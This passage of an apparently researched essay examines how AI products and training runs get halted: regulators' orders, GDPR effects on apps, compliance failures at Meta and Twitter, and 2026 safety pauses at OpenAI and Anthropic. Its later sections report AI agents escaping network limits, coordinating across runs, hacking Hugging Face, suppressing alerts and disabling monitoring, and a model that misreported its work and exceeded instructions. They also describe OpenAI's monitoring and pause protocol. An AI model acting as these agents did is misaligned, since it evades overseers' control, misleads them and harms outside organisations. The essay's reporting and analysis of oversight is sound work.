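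By the time Bard arrived on 13 July, Google had given users more information and more control over their data, and had promised the DPC a review after three months. The DPC had no formal power to approve chatbots before release, but it achieved much the same effect by asking for a document that Google's compliance staff should already have prepared.

Meta delayed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, and blamed a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to pause training on European users' data. It said in June 2024 that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The DPC had welcomed the pause and hadn't asked Meta to withhold the assistant. Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, two months before the training started. Meta said the model behind it had not been trained on European users' data, so that data can't have been essential. Meta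 may have decided the product was good enough without it, or it may have exaggerated the problem to pressure the regulator.

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming image-handling models out of the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the image models from people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained them. Meta still planned to offer the models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical to the EU's. Meta's lawyers seem to have worried more about how EU regulators would apply the law than about its text.

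In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back three features in the EU, including its AI system, Apple Intelligence, because of the Digital Markets Act. The act requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their platforms to competitors, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. Apple said that complying could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its devices. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's statement as an admission that it wanted to offer AI only where it didn't have to let rivals compete.

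Apple Intelligence came to iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the European Union at the end of March 2025. The EU's Digital Markets Act probably caused the delay, because its duties didn't cover the Mac, and Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October if they set the language to American English. The French, German, Italian and Spanish versions weren't released anywhere until the March update, so the Act didn't delay people who wanted the software in those languages.

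None of the three companies published its lawyers' advice, and each was lobbying to change European law, so it had a reason to blame that law. The dates at least show that these were delays. Google's delay was the shortest and the clearest case of a missing legal document holding up a launch.

### What happened to apps when the GDPR arrived

Counting famous products is a poor way to estimate how many obscure ones a law has stopped. The best-known attempt to measure this, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), studied mobile apps. It treated the start of the GDPR in May 2018 as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's situation roughly as an experimenter would.

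The researchers collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They counted an app as having exited after the last quarter in which they saw it. New apps were harder to count because the researchers could take several quarters to notice one, so launches near the end of the study would have been undercounted. To correct for this, they compared apps they had found equally soon after launch, for example those found within one quarter before the GDPR and those found within one quarter after it.

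About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. Over the surrounding year, about 1.1 million more apps disappeared than usual, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

Some of the missing new apps would have succeeded. The number that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages marginal projects also deprives the public of some good ones. The apps that exited were a smaller loss, since on average they had accounted for only about 3% of usage.

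The study lacks a proper control group. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU with developers in six distant countries, including Japan and India. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of the European developers' apps exited, as did 37.7% to 50% of the apps from each of the six other countries. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere or something else caused the exits.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google's cleanup of its app store, rather than the GDPR, explains the drop in apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require more up-to-date apps, and it was also removing clones and apps without privacy policies. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the total in its store did not fall comparably.

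Janßen and colleagues thought Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the spike, but they don't seem to have considered the December announcement. Their figure for exits is therefore a doubtful measure of the law's effect. The fall in launches is stronger evidence, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But Apple had started to reject apps made from templates, which could also explain the fall there.

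In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. That is about 59 developers who withheld an app, a kind of decision regulators never hear about. The figure comes from one survey in one country and excludes developers who had gone out of business.

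Companies may similarly withdraw AI products, especially if they are small and can't afford a lawyer. Google can delay a chatbot for a month to complete an impact assessment, while a two-person start-up may drop its product. Legal requirements can also drive out harmless products. In the quarter after the GDPR took effect, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions exited, compared with 15.6% of those that asked for none. This is consistent with the law discouraging intrusive apps, but if the GDPR caused these exits, it also removed many harmless apps.

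### How fast, how wide and how long

The following table counts the time to a stop from the event or complaint that seems to have set it off.

| Product or practice | Legal ground | Time to the stop | Territory | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Privacy law | 10 days after the data breach | Italy | 29 days |
| DeepSeek | Privacy law | 2 days after the first questions | Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |
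| Training on Facebook and Instagram posts | Privacy law | 8 days after complaints | EU and neighbours | 347 days |
| Training Grok on X posts | Privacy law | Days after the court application | EU and neighbours | Permanent, for three months' posts |
| Grok, over sexualised images | Rules on online content | About two weeks | Indonesia and Malaysia | 22 and 12 days |
| Face recognition at Rite Aid | Consumer protection law | Over three years after the company stopped | United States | Five years ordered |
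| Cruise driverless cars | Permit | 22 days after the crash | California | Never returned |
| Two Anthropic models | Export controls | Unclear | Unclear | 19 days |
| Waymo on freeways | Permit | 6 days after the first November incident | California | No end date |
| Bard | Privacy law | Before launch | EU | About a month |
| Meta AI | Privacy law | Before launch | EU | About nine months after Meta blamed the pause |
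| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Competition law | Before launch | EU | Five months after the American launch |

Most of these halts were fast and regional, but it is less clear whether they were temporary. In four of the nine that followed an official's intervention, the product or practice returned within a year. The other five halts were permanent or open-ended, or outlasted the business. All three delayed launches eventually went ahead.

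These halts look fast partly because of which cases become well known. Regulators in Spain, Poland and France also looked into ChatGPT's launch, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision. An investigation that runs for three years while the product stays on sale doesn't appear in a table of halts. The measured speed also depends on the starting point. Waymo's stop came six days after the November incidents but nearly six months after the first known ones in May.

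Companies often applied changes more widely than the law required. OpenAI altered ChatGPT across Europe, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in three markets outside California, and X restricted Grok worldwide. One version of a product can be cheaper to maintain than several, and a company that has fixed a danger in one place looks careless if it leaves the same danger elsewhere.

### Whether a permit stops a product sooner than a fine

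The ChatGPT case offers the most direct comparison between a stop order and a fine, because the same authority used both. The order took effect ten days after the breach. The fine came 583 days after the order, and a court overturned it. Waymo's permit restriction was about as quick as the order, as was the pause the DPC negotiated with Meta, which involved neither a permit nor a penalty.

How quickly an authority can halt an AI product seems to depend on whether it can stop the product first and finish its investigation later. Data protection authorities have this power under the GDPR, even though companies do not need a licence from them to launch a chatbot. Fines are slow because the authority has to prove a violation, hear the company's defence and then win any appeal.

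Permits make a product easier to stop in two other ways. An official can refuse a permit before the public is exposed to the product, whereas Italians used ChatGPT for four months before the authority acted. The company also has to prove that the product is fit to return. If Waymo and the DMV disagree about whether the cars now recognise a construction zone, the cars stay off the freeway during the dispute, but a company contesting a fine can usually keep selling.

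The same features make permits hard to use widely, because every harmless product also has to wait for approval, and an overworked office could delay thousands of them. Permits are manageable for California's driverless cars because only a few dozen companies are involved and people can see the danger on video. A permit office for all AI software would have to handle a number of products closer to the 4.1 million apps in the Play Store.

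The threat of a fine may still prevent a launch without any official having to intervene. Apple kept its AI off European iPhones without being ordered to, at a time when it risked a fine of up to 10% of its turnover. A fine that takes 19 months to impose is a poor way to remove a product already in use, but the prospect of one can give a compliance officer enough support to block the next product.

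## Compliance reviews that failed to stop a product

The threat of a fine helps a compliance officer only if someone consults her before the launch and her employer keeps her on. The best-documented cases are Meta and Twitter, which had both agreed to FTC consent orders requiring them to run privacy programmes. Their reviewers therefore had unusually strong legal support.

### What the FTC's order requires of Meta

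According to a US Department of Justice court filing, Facebook (now Meta) agreed in 2012 to run a privacy programme that would address the risks of giving app developers access to users' data. The government sued the company in 2019, alleging that it had failed to maintain a reasonable programme and had misled users about who received their data. Facebook settled for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. That month, Protti (2020) wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that much of the required work was already under way.

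The FTC (2019) and a summary on the legal site JD Supra describe the main steps:

1. Before Meta introduces or changes a product, service or practice, its staff review the effect on privacy. This includes WhatsApp and Instagram.
2. They write down what they decided about users' privacy.
3. Every quarter, designated compliance officers report on these reviews to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to an outside assessor. The FTC can ask for the report.
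4. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers separately certify each quarter that Meta is following the programme. Anyone who signs a false certificate risks civil and criminal penalties.
5. Every two years for 20 years, the assessor checks Meta's performance and may not simply take management's word for it. Meta chooses the assessor, and the FTC approves the choice.

Only a committee of independent directors can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg can't fire one for an unwelcome report. But these steps only require Meta to examine a risk and record a decision, not to drop a product that looks dangerous. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the order because they doubted it would constrain the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*.

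### Fewer people in Meta's reviews

For years, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach Meta's billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by NPR, reports that the company then decided to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A questionnaire that produces an "instant decision" became the normal form of review. People would still review some projects, such as those with a new kind of risk, but the product team would usually decide whether to request a human review.

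Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the software's decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be true if Meta treats many decisions in those areas as low-risk.

If the 90% applied to the about 1,800 products, features and data practices that Meta reports reviewing each month, software would handle 1,620 of them and people 180. If the software wrongly rated 1% of its cases as low-risk, about 16 a month would miss a human review they needed. An audit might catch some of these, perhaps after release. If Meta kept all its reviewers, they would have far more time for the 180 difficult cases.

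In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Protti told staff that the company needed fewer people in some roles because automated controls had replaced manual work. The FTC's order protects the compliance officers from dismissal by Zuckerberg, but not the reviewers who work under them.

Automated reviews can be better than tired human ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that they could reduce duplicated effort, though she wanted people to check them. The questionnaire is probably the weak point, because the product team fills it in. At the invented video-meeting company, a product manager who thinks of "engagement" as a measure of productivity could honestly answer no when asked whether his feature infers emotions. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments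 had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". This is much like the symbolic compliance that Waldman describes. Krieger also pointed out that the company judges product managers on things other than privacy.

The changes may affect Europeans less. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the law is stricter. If so, the same feature could get more human review in Dublin than in California, which fits the idea that reviewers' power comes from regulators.

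No public evidence connects the automation to a particular harmful launch. Meta's AI agent, Muse, may be the first test. In November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced he was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse builds profiles of its users and may have shown some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). These are still allegations. Under the FTC's order, though, Meta should have a written privacy review of Muse from before its launch. Knudsen has demanded every document on how Meta uses Muse users' data, so he may learn who or what approved Muse.

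### Chatbot rules that lawyers and the chief ethicist approved

A privacy review covers what a product does with people's data, so a chatbot that flirts with a child could pass it. Meta had other reviewers for that kind of behavior.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

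Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. If they were a mistake, reviewers from three departments had missed it or let it stand. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages with the same care, and each department checked the parts it knew about.

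The rules barred the chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice, which often leads to lawsuits. The law on what a chatbot may say to a child was much less settled. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that the legal answers weren't yet clear, but that a platform producing troubling material itself raised a different moral question from one letting users post it. A lawyer reviewing the rules might therefore have found nothing illegal. That doesn't explain the chief ethicist's approval, since an ethicist can object to something that is legal.

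Other Meta staff had objected before the rules became public. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their emails, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained and filed in court while suing Meta over sexual material that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as under-18s was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots.

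Zuckerberg apparently accepted part of this. According to one message, he thought that adults shouldn't have romantic chats with under-age characters and that at least younger teenagers shouldn't get explicit ones. But according to a summary of a meeting that February, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off and that the managers of the AI group had cited his decision.

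None of the filed messages came from Zuckerberg, so the evidence of what he decided is second-hand. Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking, and Stone said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. This objection is still better documented than most by ethics teams, because the record includes names, dates and the words staff used at the time.

In January 2026, two years after Sinha's email, Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version. The staff's warning alone had not been enough to make the company do this. By the time it acted, the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters had exposed the chatbots, members of Congress had protested, and the New Mexico trial was a few weeks away.

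A jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law in a case brought by New Mexico, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The case was about Facebook and Instagram more broadly, so the verdict doesn't establish who overruled whom on the chatbots.

### Twitter without its compliance chiefs

Twitter's consent order was newer than Meta's. Users had given Twitter their phone numbers for security, and it used them to target advertising, which violated a 2011 order. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and to set up a comprehensive privacy and security programme within 180 days.

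After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, lost about half his team, some 15 or 16 people, to layoffs and resignations. On 9 November the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, resigned by email, citing "great personal risk based on company decisions by new leadership". *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* (Swift, 2024) quotes the email from unsealed court records. Kieran and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, left at about the same time. Twitter had to send the FTC a compliance report on 10 November, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022).

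Late on 10 November, Musk told some of the remaining security and privacy staff that he alone was responsible for obeying the order. One of Twitter's lawyers told employees in a memo that any liability was the company's, Fortune (2022) reported. This was presumably meant to calm employees who feared prosecution, but reducing their fear may also have given them less reason to object to the next product.

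Musk was then rushing out Twitter Blue, a subscription that let anyone buy the blue tick previously reserved for verified accounts. Kissner and others warned the new leadership that criminals would use it to impersonate people. A former employee testified that Musk insisted on launching "right now", according to Newsday, though the remaining staff were struggling to keep the service running. Twitter launched the subscription without the usual security and privacy review. Impostors bought ticks for accounts in the names of people such as George W. Bush, and the company withdrew the new version within days.

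The FTC questioned several former employees under oath. In September 2023 the US Department of Justice summarised their testimony in its *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a response to the company's attempt to escape the consent order. *Another Elon Musk book dropped on Tuesday* (Morris, 2023) quotes the main findings about reviews. Kissner said that the checks on product launches and on access to data had been "effectively dismantled". About half of the controls in the security programme had no one in charge. Kieran said the same of about 37% of the privacy controls. Andrew Sayler, a director of security engineering, said the company had ignored some of his team's advice on limiting impersonation.

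Staff skipped the formal review of Twitter Blue, and executives went ahead with the product despite having heard the substance of what the review would probably have found. Even if staff had completed the review, Musk would have been free to ignore it.

X, formerly Twitter, said that bias had tainted the FTC's investigation and accused the agency of trying to influence Ernst & Young, the firm X had first hired as its outside assessor. Ernst & Young had quit in February 2023 without producing a report, citing the departures and a lack of support from X. In November 2023 a judge refused to end the settlement because the duties X disliked came from the FTC's own order, not the court's. The ruling doesn't establish that X had broken the order. The witnesses had left the company on bad terms, although they risked a perjury charge if they lied.

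### The request that Twitter's staff refused

The same depleted staff did block a demand from the journalist Bari Weiss for full access to Twitter's systems. Musk wanted to give journalists access to the company's internal records so that they could write about its former management, and Weiss arrived at the headquarters one night and made the demand on his authority.

Colleagues had already created accounts that would have let Weiss see users' private information. The security staff never handed over the accounts and instead set up what one of them called "a safer alternative". Sayler testified that he didn't believe Weiss had got direct access, though other employees may have looked things up for her.

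These employees were no more senior than the people who lost the argument over Twitter Blue, but they controlled the accounts, so Weiss couldn't get in unless one of them acted. Product engineers could ship Twitter Blue without any action from security. A lock on the release software may therefore do more to help a compliance team stop a product than another line in the company's policy. Musk could still have fired all the employees who controlled the accounts and found someone willing to open them.

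### A security chief's lawsuit over WhatsApp

Most of this evidence became public through government lawsuits, but employees sometimes sue too. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in a federal court in California. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper checks, that this violated the FTC's order, and that Meta retaliated after he warned Zuckerberg and other executives.

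Meta said it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was misrepresenting its security work. The US Department of Labor had already rejected his complaint of retaliation. That decision counts against his account of why he lost his job, but it doesn't settle whether the engineers had the access he described. If they did, the FTC's order against Meta had failed in a different way from its order against Twitter, because a review before launch does little about a weakness in a product that has been running for years.

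### Which of these failures ethics boards share

An executive who has already decided to launch a product can bypass either an ethics board or a compliance team. Musk released Twitter Blue without a privacy review, and Axon's chief executive announced armed drones without asking his ethics board. Both kinds of reviewer also rely on the company for staff and information, and an executive who can't fire the head of compliance can still shrink the department.

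Even when compliance staff are overruled, their written warnings can later become evidence. Kissner's resignation email did because the FTC could demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Sinha's email came out in a similar way. When OpenAI's wellbeing council objected to erotic chats, the public learned of it from leaks to a newspaper. An executive who overrules a compliance officer has to consider that a judge may later read the officer's warning. That risk should make some executives decide more carefully and others pay closer attention to what their staff write down.

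Being asked too narrow a question should mainly be a problem for compliance teams, since an ethics board can object to a product that breaks no rule. An ethics reviewer may still not object, as when Meta's chief ethicist approved its chatbot rules. The document doesn't give a reason for the approval. Perhaps the chief ethicist, like the lawyers, had to judge a long list of sample answers, when the better question was whether children should have romantic chatbots at all.

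An ethics board can't impose fines, and those that regulators impose can be small enough for a company to treat as a business expense. Twitter's $150 million penalty was about a third of 1% of the $44 billion Musk paid for the company, and a buyer in a hurry could easily have accepted another like it. Larger penalties might change this. In October 2026 PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported a penalty five times as large as the FTC's in 2019 for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook. If awards of that size survive on appeal, Meta's lawyers will have a stronger case against the next risky launch, though the money can't undo what happened to users in the meantime.

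Poor enforcement makes a compliance team more like an ethics board, because executives stop believing that anyone outside the company will act. Both companies have been trying to weaken the FTC's oversight of them. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta argued that only a federal court, not the FTC, had authority over the company's $5 billion settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

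In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel its order against the company or end it that year. According to the FTC's summary (2026), X argued that everyone responsible for the old failures had left, that it now had a world-class privacy programme, and that the order cost it millions of dollars for protections other laws already required. Senators replied in a letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that a company can't escape its obligations by changing its name.

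The FTC also lost its independence from the president in a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. A company with allies in the White House may now find it easier to have an order lifted. Swift (2026), in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, expects other large technology companies to ask for the same relief if X succeeds. If Meta won that relief, it could keep its privacy reviews, but its reviewers could no longer tell a product manager that a federal order requires the reviews.

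## Models and training runs stopped under AI developers' own safety rules

Reviewers at Meta and Twitter were backed by a federal order and still lost to executives who wanted to launch. Developers of the most capable AI models have instead adopted safety frameworks that set thresholds before anyone has a launch date to protect. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training or releases in 2026, and the models mattered far more to them than one credit-scoring deal did to Google. But a published threshold clearly played a part in only one of these halts, and it doesn't seem to have prompted that one.

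### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's rules are called the Preparedness Framework. They cover a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A new model goes through roughly three steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, which are cheap enough to repeat as training goes on. If the scores look worrying, experts test the model more thoroughly, for example by asking it to break into a well-defended practice network.
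2. The staff report what the model can do and how well the planned safeguards would contain it.
3. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides, and the foundation's safety committee can still halt a release.

A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. One rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and the 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. For cyberattacks, SiliconANGLE describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

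This definition still leaves room for argument. Suppose a model breaks into eight of ten practice networks, but an expert gave it a hint in three of them. The advisory group would have to decide whether that counts as "without human help", and Altman whether he agrees with the group.

The ratings also measure what a model can do, which is a poor predictor of what it will do. Most of the problems in 2026 concerned models' behaviour, and a model of modest ability could deceive its users every day while staying below every threshold.

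### The traffic that engineers saw in May

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have been separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a UN scientific panel, report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI deleted the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they relied on. The agents had a replacement board running within days of testing resuming.

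In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

Nobody is known to have overruled a warning in those two months. Odd network traffic often comes from a badly configured program, and an engineer who stopped a test every time would soon annoy colleagues. The thresholds didn't help because they apply to test scores, not entries in a network log. As with the unapproved Bing test in India, the people with the authority to stop the work probably didn't know of any reason to stop it.

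OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, sets out when staff are expected to pause an activity that may have breached a critical security boundary. The company's earlier monitoring focused on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. New monitoring software inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the software finds a likely breach, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

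In May, engineers let the tests continue when they couldn't explain the traffic, but the new rule requires engineers to stop when they can't explain an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, staff have to impose it. The rule also depends on the alert arriving. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

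### OpenAI's training pause and the Critical rating

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for succeeding at tasks. This can also teach a model to cheat, and OpenAI and Anthropic both identified it as a source of their agents' misbehaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company trained smaller models to check its safeguards.

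OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The dates suggest that OpenAI first stopped work because of the attack, before it had rated Astra. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman had said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI did not decide that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. Altman may have meant the research work that OpenAI stopped immediately after the attack, not the two-week pause, but that work also stopped before the decision.

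The rating probably did determine how OpenAI handled Astra afterwards. From 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model. Much of that work stayed on hold until engineers had moved it to better-protected systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical without waiting for proof, as a cautious company would. Some Astra training continued, so the halt was only partial. In its announcement OpenAI doesn't mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a decision by Altman or a review by the foundation's committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the company followed its usual steps.

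OpenAI was under outside pressure too. In late July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lawmakers were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a story on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Executives who expected Congress to act had an extra reason to show that they could stop without being forced to, though neither the statement nor the bill obliged OpenAI to pause.

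Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, Nolan writes. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. That is roughly one per 35,000 records, so a reviewer reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed them.

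No published threshold is known to have triggered Anthropic's summer pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company may well have the right reason for stopping after an accident, but nobody can know beforehand whether it will stop.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

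On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it exceeded its instructions more often. It carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. For example, if a company asked such a model to tidy its customer records, the model might copy them to an outside service without mentioning it.

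GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of safety staff helping to stop a major product shortly before launch. It was weeks or even days from reaching ChatGPT's users, and no law is known to have blocked its release. The ethics committees at Google, IBM and Microsoft, by contrast, mostly turned down early requests from single customers.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used a published threshold when it decided to shelve the model. The Preparedness Framework's capability ratings don't measure honesty. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI said the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"] for safety. But Jain explained the decision by comparing the model with the previous one, which suggests a judgement about reliability more than a fixed pass mark. Researchers raised the concerns in internal tests, and management accepted them.

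Management also had commercial reasons to accept them. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so a test for dishonesty is partly a test of quality. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI the same month, and another escaped agent would have been very damaging. Dropping GPT-6.1, which never came out, also did less commercial harm than it first appears to, since OpenAI was still selling its predecessor and had better models in development. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a successor. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also published that month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

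### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it.

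No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard "than we had at that time", in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). So Anthropic set the standard and found that it did not meet it at about the same time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the usual order in established risk management is to decide how much risk is acceptable before measuring it. They find that the practices emerging at AI developers often don't fit the established methods. In this case the departure made Anthropic more cautious, but executives who can raise a standard this way can also lower it if their company falls behind.

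This was an executive's judgement, though Amodei didn't make it in isolation. METR had reported weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public for the first time, raising $81 billion. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently didn't panic over the six-week delay.

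One commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone could know that the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. Outsiders would find that hard to rule out, but there are two reasons to think the delay is more than a gap in the schedule. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety projects such as alignment. Anthropic's shares also now trade publicly, so investors could sue over a false statement about its plans.

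The delay may not slow the arrival of dangerous AI by much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

The two numbers differ so much because only one activity has stopped. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks and use them in January. Their existing models can help with that research.

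Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The shorter halt has the larger effect because it applies to each new model, when that model would start speeding up the research.

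| Measure | Calendar time | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks, once | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic's waiting period, if kept throughout | 14 days per new model | About 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days per new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

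These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much longer slowdown. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth much more than three days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is less patient. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. By that analogy, he now says, the slowdown on offer would reduce the car's speed by 5 km/h.

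Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress by January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. It has separately stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that halt has no end date.

### What decided each halt

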